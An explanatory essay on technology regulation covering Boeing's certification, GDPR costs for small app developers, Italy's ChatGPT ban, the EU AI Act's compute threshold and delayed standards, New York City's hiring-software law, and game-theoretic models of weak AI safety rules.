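In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says* reports that four key bolts were missing. This was a factory mistake, not a design flaw. The FAA had already taken over issuing certificates for new MAX aircraft from Boeing, but that was not enough to catch the missing bolts.

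The FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three more years in 2025 after seeing improvements "in most areas", according to Air Freight News. That September, the FAA and Boeing began issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that both had found similar production quality, and it let Boeing issue certificates for all of these aircraft from 20 July 2026.

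Alternating weeks made the comparison fairer than most that regulators have, because Boeing and the FAA judged the same production lines over the same months. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and may have been more careful than they will be when the FAA pays less attention. The trial also tested only whether Boeing could tell if an aircraft matched its approved design, and the MCAS flaw in the MAX aircraft that crashed was part of that design.

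## European data protection and AI law: costs for small firms and slipping deadlines

European data protection law imposes many of the same duties on Google and on a single programmer with one small app. The programmer cannot spread the cost of compliance the way Boeing could spread the cost of certifying the 737 MAX over hundreds of aircraft. The law probably reduced the number of small software products, though perhaps by less than the best-known estimate. The European Union's AI Act makes more allowance for small firms, but the technical standards companies needed to comply with some of its main duties were not ready in time.

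### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

The European Union (EU) passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. The law governs how organisations handle personal data. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data, and people can ask it to show them, correct or delete the data it holds about them. The law applies to firms anywhere in the world that handle the data of people in the EU.

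Suppose making an app comply costs €3,000 in legal advice and programming, however many people use it. The owner of an app that earns €300,000 a year can easily afford that, but if an app will earn only €2,000 over the rest of its life, its owner will withdraw it. The cost also discourages new apps. A developer who expects to spend €20,000 building an app and earn €22,000 from it would go ahead if there were no law, but would lose €1,000 after paying to comply.

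The maximum fine is also harsher for small firms, because it is €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. The maximum is €400 million for a company with revenue of €10 billion, but €20 million for a company with revenue of €1 million, which is twenty times its revenue. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a small firm should not expect to pay anything close to the maximum, but the owner of an app that makes little money may not want to take the risk.

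### Apps that disappeared and apps that never arrived

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number on offer fell by about a third, from 2.8 million in late 2017 to 1.9 million a year later. Few people used the apps that left, which together had only about 3 per cent of the market.

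The fall in new apps mattered more. Janßen and colleagues found that launches fell by 47 per cent after the GDPR. They collected apps by following Google's suggestions of similar ones, so the newest apps had had less time to turn up in their data. They corrected for this by comparing apps found within the same number of quarters after launch. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40 per cent, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed and drop only the failures.

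They then estimated what users lost, using a model of how readily people switch between apps. In the model, removing 47 per cent of apps at random reduced the benefit to users by only 32 per cent, because some people found a substitute. This is a forecast of the long run, when every app on sale would date from after the GDPR. It assumes that the law caused the whole fall in launches and that the fall would last.

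The first assumption is doubtful for the same reason as Peltzman's estimate for new drugs, in which he attributed the entire fall after 1962 to a change in the law. Janßen and colleagues looked for apps that the GDPR had not affected and could not find any. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers left the store. In six distant countries, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. They concluded that the law had effects far outside Europe. That is possible, since the law covers foreign firms with European users, but the same pattern would appear if something else had caused the exits.

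Google's own actions, rather than the law, may have caused the spike in app exits. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a reply to the study, notes that Google began removing outdated apps in 2017 and that the total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall similarly. It argues that nobody can separate the effects of Google's actions from those of the law without Google's data. Janßen and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it because Google's deadline for apps to publish a privacy policy passed in March 2017, more than a year before the spike. They also found that apps asking for sensitive information, such as a phone's location, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as other apps (29.7 per cent against 15.6 per cent).

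The evidence for the fall in launches is stronger than the evidence for the exits, because launches also halved in Apple's store. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey did not include developers who had already given up. These answers are strong evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of apps, but they don't show that it halved the number of new ones.

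### Fewer suppliers and less investment

The GDPR could also help large firms by leading customers to favour them. Most websites use outside suppliers for jobs such as selling advertisements and counting visitors, and many of these suppliers collect personal data. A website worried about legal risk might keep a well-known supplier and drop an obscure one. Suppose ten sites use a large supplier and ten use a small one. If one site drops the large supplier and five drop the small one, the large supplier's share rises from 50 to 64 per cent, even though it has lost a customer.

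Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) studied more than 27,000 popular websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites' use of suppliers fell by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU, while concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data. The researchers suggest that large suppliers may have had more resources for compliance, though sites may also have preferred them because their products were better.

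Fewer suppliers also means fewer companies collecting data about each visitor, so the 15 per cent fall was partly what the law intended. By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared from the overall figures, but they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely. The law seems to have lost much of its effect, good and bad, where companies did not expect enforcement.

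Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* compares investment in young technology companies in Europe with investment in those in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law. After 2018, European ventures had fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The effect was strongest for newer companies and for those that relied on data or sold to consumers. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* puts the relative fall in investment at 36 per cent.

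A fall measured relative to the United States can exaggerate Europe's loss. Suppose investors put €100 million into each region before the law, then moved €15 million from Europe to the United States. Europe would have lost 15 per cent, but the gap between the regions would be €30 million. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, Jia, Jin and Wagman recognised that money might have moved this way, and that investors might only have been waiting to see how the law worked. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a later study by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), found that American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone, which suggests that some of the change was in who was willing to invest.

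### What privacy gained

The measured gains in privacy are small. About 50 per cent of apps launched before the GDPR asked for at least one sensitive permission, compared with about 44 per cent of those launched afterwards. The share had already been falling, and when Janßen and colleagues allowed for that trend, the law's apparent effect shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3. Among all apps, weighted by usage, the share that asked for such permissions fell from 75 to 71 per cent.

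Tracking in Android apps did not fall after the GDPR took effect. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) examined the code of nearly a million apps from 2017 and another million from 2020. The share that could send data to at least one tracking company rose from 88 to 91 per cent, and the number of tracking addresses in the typical app rose from 9 to 11. Tracking might have grown faster without the law, but this comparison cannot show whether it would have.

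Neither study measures all the benefits the GDPR was meant to bring, such as letting people have an old medical record deleted or making companies store data more securely for fear of a fine. By April 2022, regulators had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion. The estimate of what users lost also treats every use of an app as a benefit. Users who did not know that an app was selling their location may have overvalued the app, and such hidden information was one reason to regulate.

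The GDPR imposed real costs on small developers, and there is only weak evidence that it improved privacy much in return. This doesn't show net harm, because nobody has put a credible value on any privacy gained.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. The service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

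*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined what happened to programmers' output when ChatGPT suddenly became unavailable in Italy. It used data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That figure measured only the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a finished version of some software. Such releases are rare, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

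Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which did not reproduce the main result. It compared Italian programmers with Austrian, French and Spanish ones, more than 36,000 in all, over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems people had reported in their software.

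Programmers who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, whom the study treats as less experienced, produced more during the ban. They were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have given them faulty code that took time to fix, or it may have distracted them. Programmers could still use other AI tools during the ban, including GitHub's own. AI systems now write code far better than they did in early 2023, so a ban today could have a very different effect.

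Many Italians also looked for ways round the ban. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study, found that searches for VPNs returned to normal once the ban ended.

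Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN during the ban still sent OpenAI the same conversations, so the ban gave them no extra privacy. Any benefit probably came from putting pressure on OpenAI to answer the regulator. Productivity studies don't measure that benefit, but they found little loss of productivity from the ban.

### A draft written before ChatGPT

Italy could act quickly because the GDPR applies to personal data whatever kind of software uses it. The AI Act needed much more rewriting. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as rating citizens on their social behaviour, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing between job applicants. It placed few or no duties on most other uses.

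This approach suits software built for one purpose but fits ChatGPT poorly, because ChatGPT can rank job applicants, write a poem or plan a holiday. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the draft, while the EU was still negotiating. Lawmakers responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, which require developers to document how their models work and publish a summary of their training data. The law entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

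This is an unusually clear case of the pacing problem. The EU caught up before the law was final, but it had to design the new rules quickly for a technology that few people had used two years earlier. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that lawmakers are most likely to guess wrong at this stage.

### A threshold that ages

The most vulnerable of these guesses is the AI Act's threshold for training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

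For most language models, a rough formula for the amount of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

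Lawmakers chose computation because developers can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, and because more computation had generally produced more capable models. But as chips get cheaper, more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable, and as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and would escape the presumption even though it was just as dangerous. The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question, which developers can increase to get better answers.

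Raising the threshold would exclude the unremarkable models but also more of the efficient and dangerous ones, while lowering it would cover more of both. Any fixed number will therefore become a worse guide over time, much as the 40-bit limit on exported encryption did.

The AI Act is easier to correct than the encryption rules were. The Commission can change the threshold without proposing a new law, although the European Parliament and national governments can object. It can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt. These provisions address much of the problem, provided that officials notice when the threshold no longer identifies the right models.

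### Standards that ran late

A more immediate problem was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The AI Act requires such systems to be suitably accurate and secure, for example, but leaves the details to standards that two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are still writing. If a company follows the official standards, regulators presume that it has complied with the law. Adam Leon Smith explains in a newsletter on the delay that without them, a company has to work out for itself how to prove compliance, which is more complicated and expensive. This is another fixed cost that a company with a large legal department can bear more easily than a start-up can.

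The standards were due in August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk duties were to begin. CEN and CENELEC then postponed them to 2026. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, several were delayed again, to April 2027, and some governments called for a freeze on parts of the law until the standards were ready. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules.

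Standards for general-purpose models are even further away. The Commission decided to try a voluntary code of practice first, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. It wanted the new dates to depend on when standards and other help for companies became available. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan. It adopted this position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

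The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set fixed dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. By then, a company that had prepared on time had already spent much of the money the delay was meant to save.

The current dates below come from that regulation and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

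| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content (systems already on sale by August 2026) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
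| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

All the duties in the first five rows therefore apply in December 2026, though companies with general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models and order changes. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Only the duties for high-risk systems, which made up most of the original draft, have not begun.

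The delay will have effects after 2027, because the high-risk duties mostly do not cover systems already on sale when they begin. If a company sells even one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The omnibus gave companies another 16 months to bring systems such as hiring software to market under this exemption. The exemption also gives them a reason to avoid improving that software afterwards, much as Boeing had a reason to keep its changes to the 737 small. It is also a barrier to entry, because a newcomer in 2028 will have to bear the full cost of compliance while older rivals do not.

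In other respects, the AI Act treats small firms better than the GDPR does. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a small firm is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue. Where the limits are €15 million and 3 per cent, a company with revenue of €1 million risks at most €30,000. The omnibus extended this protection to somewhat larger firms. It also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality control system, previously open only to the smallest, and weakened the duty on firms of every size to train their staff in AI.

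### Premature law or successful lobbying?

One view of the delay is that the law was premature, because lawmakers tried to regulate in detail before engineers had agreed how to measure whether an AI system was accurate or fair enough. The EU set a deadline for high-risk systems before anyone knew how long the standards would take. The EU explained in the omnibus that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the old date could increase costs significantly.

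The other view is that the law was workable and companies lobbied successfully to delay it. *AI Act changes*, an article by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes "intense lobbying" to delay the high-risk duties. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards are not ready, so late standards did not make a delay of this length inevitable. The Commission was drafting fallback guidelines, but an official quoted in Bertuzzi's *There's no plan B over AI Act's standards, EU Commission official says* (2025) said there was no alternative to standards for complying with the high-risk rules.

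The evidence of regulatory capture is incomplete by the three tests that Carpenter and Moss propose. Companies clearly wanted the delay and lobbied for it, and it postponed protections that the EU had decided were in the public interest. It is much less clear that the lobbying caused the delay, since the standards were late anyway and some governments wanted a pause for that reason. The omnibus also banned a new category of AI systems and left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged, although those rules apply to some of the richest companies in the industry. Lobbying may have made the delay longer than necessary, but the missing standards were a good reason for some delay.

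Nobody has measured how much the postponement has harmed the public. The GDPR and discrimination law still protect job applicants, for example, so they lose only the extra protection the AI Act would have given them over 16 months. If the last standards arrive in April 2027, companies will have about eight months to apply them before the first high-risk duties begin. The EU would find it much harder to justify another postponement once the standards were finished.

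## Rules placed on users of AI: New York City's hiring law and a model of backfire

The European Union has postponed its rules on hiring software until December 2027, but a New York City law on the same kind of software took effect in July 2023. Local Law 144 places duties on employers, who mostly rent the software, but not on the companies that build it. The law has had little visible effect, because employers can decide for themselves whether it applies to them and the city has rarely checked. Economic theory suggests that even a perfectly enforced rule on the users of AI can make a product less safe if it lets the developer leave the safety work to its customers.

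### What the law requires

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, after troubled efforts to make the city government's own algorithms more transparent. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, delayed it twice while writing the detailed rules.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify people, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a program counts as substantially assisting only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

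An employer with such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias by sex and ethnicity. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects people from each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it.

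Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. The law allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The City Council was relying on publicity to let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, and to push employers who feared bad publicity or a lawsuit to look for fairer software.

The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing. An employer may leave some periods out of the historical data if it discloses the choice.

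### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). The 267 employers with job openings in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both documents.

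These figures don't show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. An employer for which the students found nothing may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way that the law does not cover. It may have sent its notices by email, or put its audit on a page the students missed. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have decided not to publish a bad result. An outsider cannot tell these employers apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and they could not calculate what share of employers obeyed the law or what share broke it.

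They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the students began their search. It did not reply when the researchers asked why.

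The study covered only the law's first few months and mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates. Compliance may have differed in other kinds of work, and it may have improved since.

### How employers could leave the law

The department's definition of a covered tool depends on how an employer uses the software, which only the employer knows. Suppose two employers use the same program to score applicants. The first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and references 30 per cent each. The law applies to this employer because the score counts for more than any other factor. It does not apply to the second, which gives the score 33 per cent, interviews 34 per cent and references 33 per cent, even though a low score from a biased program could keep an applicant from getting the job at either company.

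An employer can therefore avoid the law by changing a few percentages in its hiring policy or describing the policy differently. Nobody can formally challenge that decision. Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144, and they seldom know enough to complain to the city because they can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

The law also gave employers with biased tools a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for the person suing. Suppose an employer that hides such an audit has a 1 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine for a year, so its expected fine is $5,475. If publishing the audit would raise its chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit by five percentage points, the expected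 cost of obeying the law is $50,000. An employer with a fair tool faces much less risk from publishing, which may be why most of the published ratios looked good.

Many laws leave firms to work out whether they are covered, because officials cannot examine every firm in advance. This works when officials can check a firm's answer later, as a tax inspector can by asking for a company's accounts. According to Wright and colleagues, Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative or demand internal documents, so enforcement depended on complaints from people who could not see the violations.

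### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

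Complaints were not getting through either. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline, operators misdirected 75 per cent of the calls. According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department received two complaints in the two years. Because the system relied on complaints, the law was hardly enforced.

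The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly, and where appropriate interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. In 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that the city's strategy on AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) noted that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. That advice came in an alert mainly about prices and subscriptions, and law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent. The department is better equipped than it was, but more staff will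 not enable outsiders to see which employers the law covers.

### Ineffective or harmful?

Employers who took Local Law 144 seriously paid for audits and exposed themselves to lawsuits, while those who ignored it or interpreted it as not covering them paid nothing. If employers published mainly the favourable results, applicants may also have formed too high an opinion of hiring software in general.

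The law may also have had benefits. Wright and colleagues think it is most likely to help by making employers ask what their software does and whether they need it. The employer that gave up its tools in New York is some evidence of this, but it presumably went back to human reviewers, and no law requires an audit of them. The switch helped applicants if those reviewers are less biased than the software, but increased discrimination if they are more biased.

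Nobody knows which of these happened, and the published audits are too few and too selective to show whether discrimination rose or fell. Employers already had to obey federal discrimination law, so Local Law 144 most likely changed little in either direction. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however an employer says it uses the scores. They also suggest collecting the audits in one public place and setting a minimum impact ratio. These changes would address most of the problems above, but employers would still bear a duty that the software's developers are better placed to meet. The city could not easily shift that duty to the developers, because many of them are based elsewhere.

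### A model in which a weak rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to work out what happens when a rule applies to only one of the companies behind an AI product. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A second company, the deployer, adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. The two share the revenue from the finished product.

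Safety in the model is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to β₀ and the deployer then raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product. If the developer receives a share δ of the revenue, the two companies' returns are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety work it does, so doubling the work quadruples the cost. Sharing the work between two companies therefore costs less than having one do it all.

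For example, if r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the developer and deployer split the revenue equally, the developer's return is β₁/2 − β₀² and the deployer's is β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)².

Solving the model starts with the deployer, because it moves last. Each extra unit of safety brings the deployer half a unit of revenue and costs it 2(β₁ − β₀). With no rule, it adds safety until the two are equal, which means it always adds 0.25 to whatever level it receives. The developer knows this, so it expects a return of (β₀ + 0.25)/2 − β₀², which is highest when β₀ is also 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

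Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the level the product had already reached. The developer can now do no safety work and still be sure of a product with a safety level of 0.49, because the law obliges the deployer to make up the difference. The developer's return rises from 0.1875 to 0.49/2 = 0.245. The deployer has to do all the work, at a cost of 0.49² = 0.2401, and is left with a return of 0.0049. That is still slightly better than giving up, so the deployer complies but does no more than the law requires. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

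A lower floor can do more damage. If the developer invests nothing in safety and the deployer just meets a floor of F, the developer earns F/2, which is more than its ordinary return of 0.1875 when F is above 0.375. The deployer earns F/2 − F², which is positive when F is below 0.5. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore leads the developer to stop investing and lowers safety to the floor. A floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue from a less safe product than it would save on safety work.

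The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak floor on the deployer will always backfire as long as each company gets some of the revenue. A developer with a small share gains less from cutting back, and the range of harmful floors is narrower. If the developer gets a fifth of the revenue instead of half, that range is only 0.45 to 0.5. In the paper's own example, the floor is 0.49 and the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule. The developer then gets about 88 per cent of the revenue and does half the safety work, but final safety is still 0.49.

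### Floors that help both companies

In the same model, some rules would benefit both companies. Suppose the regulator requires the developer to bring safety to 0.5 and the deployer to raise it to 1. Each company adds 0.5, at a cost of 0.25, and receives revenue of 0.5. Safety doubles from 0.5 to 1, and each company's return rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Both would be better off, but they don't do this without a rule because neither can rely on the other. If the developer voluntarily raised safety to 0.5, the deployer would still add only 0.25, because that maximizes its own return. Final safety would be 0.75, the deployer would earn 0.3125, and the developer would earn only 0.125, less than if it had not raised safety. The rule assures the developer that the deployer will do its part. A contract could do the same if a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it.

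This gives a more innocent explanation than Stigler's for why companies sometimes ask for regulation. They may want protection from competitors, but they may also want a promise that their business partners cannot break. Industry support alone is therefore weak evidence of capture.

The table compares five rules, using the formulas of Laufer and colleagues with the revenue split held at half.

| Rule | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's return | Deployer's return |
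|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third row shows that a rule on the deployer alone does not have to backfire. A floor of 1 is high enough that the deployer would give up if the developer did nothing, so the developer does just enough to keep it in business. Safety rises as much as it does with floors on both companies, but the developer takes all the profit. In this model, safety falls when the floor is both weak and placed on the deployer alone.

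### How far to trust the model

The model treats safety as a single quantity, so a unit of safety from the deployer fully replaces a unit from the developer. Laufer and colleagues kept this assumption when they simulated 49,686 games in which the companies also chose a level of performance, and weak floors still backfired in some of them. Real safety work is often less interchangeable. An employer that rents a biased program can ignore its scores or change the pass mark, but usually can't retrain it. If the deployer could not replace the developer's work, a developer that did none would have no product to sell, and would be much less tempted to cut back.

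Another assumption in the model is that revenue rises with safety, so the companies invest in safety even without a rule. That may be true of faults that annoy customers, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, but it is much less true when the harm falls on other people. An employer, for example, may pay no more for software that treats applicants fairly, except to avoid lawsuits. If safety earned nothing, neither company would provide any without a rule, so a floor could not reduce it. Backfire is therefore a greater risk where the market already provides a fair amount of safety than where it provides little and the case for regulation is strongest.

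Finally, in the model the deployer always obeys the rule or leaves the market, but in practice it might stay and ignore the rule. With a floor of 0.49 and no help from the developer, the deployer earns 0.0049 by complying, but would earn 0.0625 by ignoring the rule and adding its usual 0.25. If the developer expects the deployer to ignore the rule, it gains nothing by cutting back, because final safety would be only 0.25 and its return would fall to 0.125. It carries on as before, and the rule has no effect. In this example, the developer gains from cutting back only if it thinks the deployer is more than about 52 per cent likely to comply. If it cuts back and the deployer ignores the rule, safety falls to 0.25, which is much worse than under perfect enforcement, so a half-enforced rule can be more dangerous than one that everybody ignores.

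New York's Local Law 144 is closer to a rule that everybody ignores than to a demonstration of the backfire effect. The law set no minimum standard for hiring software, so developers had no reason to expect employers to repair biased tools to meet one. Nobody has measured whether developers spent less on fairness after 2023. The law is good evidence about weak enforcement and poorly written definitions, but the backfire effect remains theoretical.

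### A model in which moderate rules help

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) uses a newer model and reaches a more favourable conclusion about the same kind of rule. It considers one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider and the agencies can all reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider's training benefits every agency, while each agency's training benefits only that agency.

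In this model, a minimum safety level for the firms never reduces investment by either the firms or the provider. If the minimum is below what the firms would have reached anyway, nothing changes. If it is higher, total investment rises. A minimum for the provider doesn't reduce total investment either, though the firms may respond by investing less themselves.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and detailed bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree how to split the revenue before the developer does any safety work, so the developer can't charge extra for reducing the deployer's work. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its safety work first and then negotiates its fees. Suppose ten firms must each spend $100 to meet a legal minimum, and the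 provider could halve that cost for all of them by spending $300. If it could recover 70 per cent of their $500 total saving through higher fees, it would collect $350, or $50 more than it spent.

Neither paper tests its model against data, so they can't show how often weak rules backfire. They do suggest that backfire is more likely when a developer receives a fixed share of revenue under an existing contract, and less likely when it can charge more for a safer model. Even then, Tsoy finds that the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it does not receive the full value of its work. A rule could still help, as could a subsidy, which would raise investment without cutting profits but would cost the government money.

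Tsoy's result depends on strong assumptions too. Enforcement is again perfect, the firms are all alike, and AI never gives one firm enough of an advantage to drive out the others. The model also covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks, so it offers little guidance on laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

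Very strict rules can still do harm in Tsoy's model. Each increase in required safety costs more than the last and prevents fewer accidents. At some point the firms would do better without the AI, or the provider can no longer cover its costs and leaves the market. The firms then go back to their old methods, which ends the AI's accidents but also its savings. Outside the model, they might switch to a provider the rule doesn't cover, and some of the accidents would still happen.

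## Company influence on American frontier AI laws

New York City's hiring law regulated the users of AI systems but not the developers. Several state legislatures have tried to regulate frontier developers directly, and the companies have lobbied over the bills. Critics accuse the companies of capturing these laws. Some think companies want weak rules or none, while others think the largest companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The history of four state bills gives some support to the first accusation and much less to the second.

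### SB 1047

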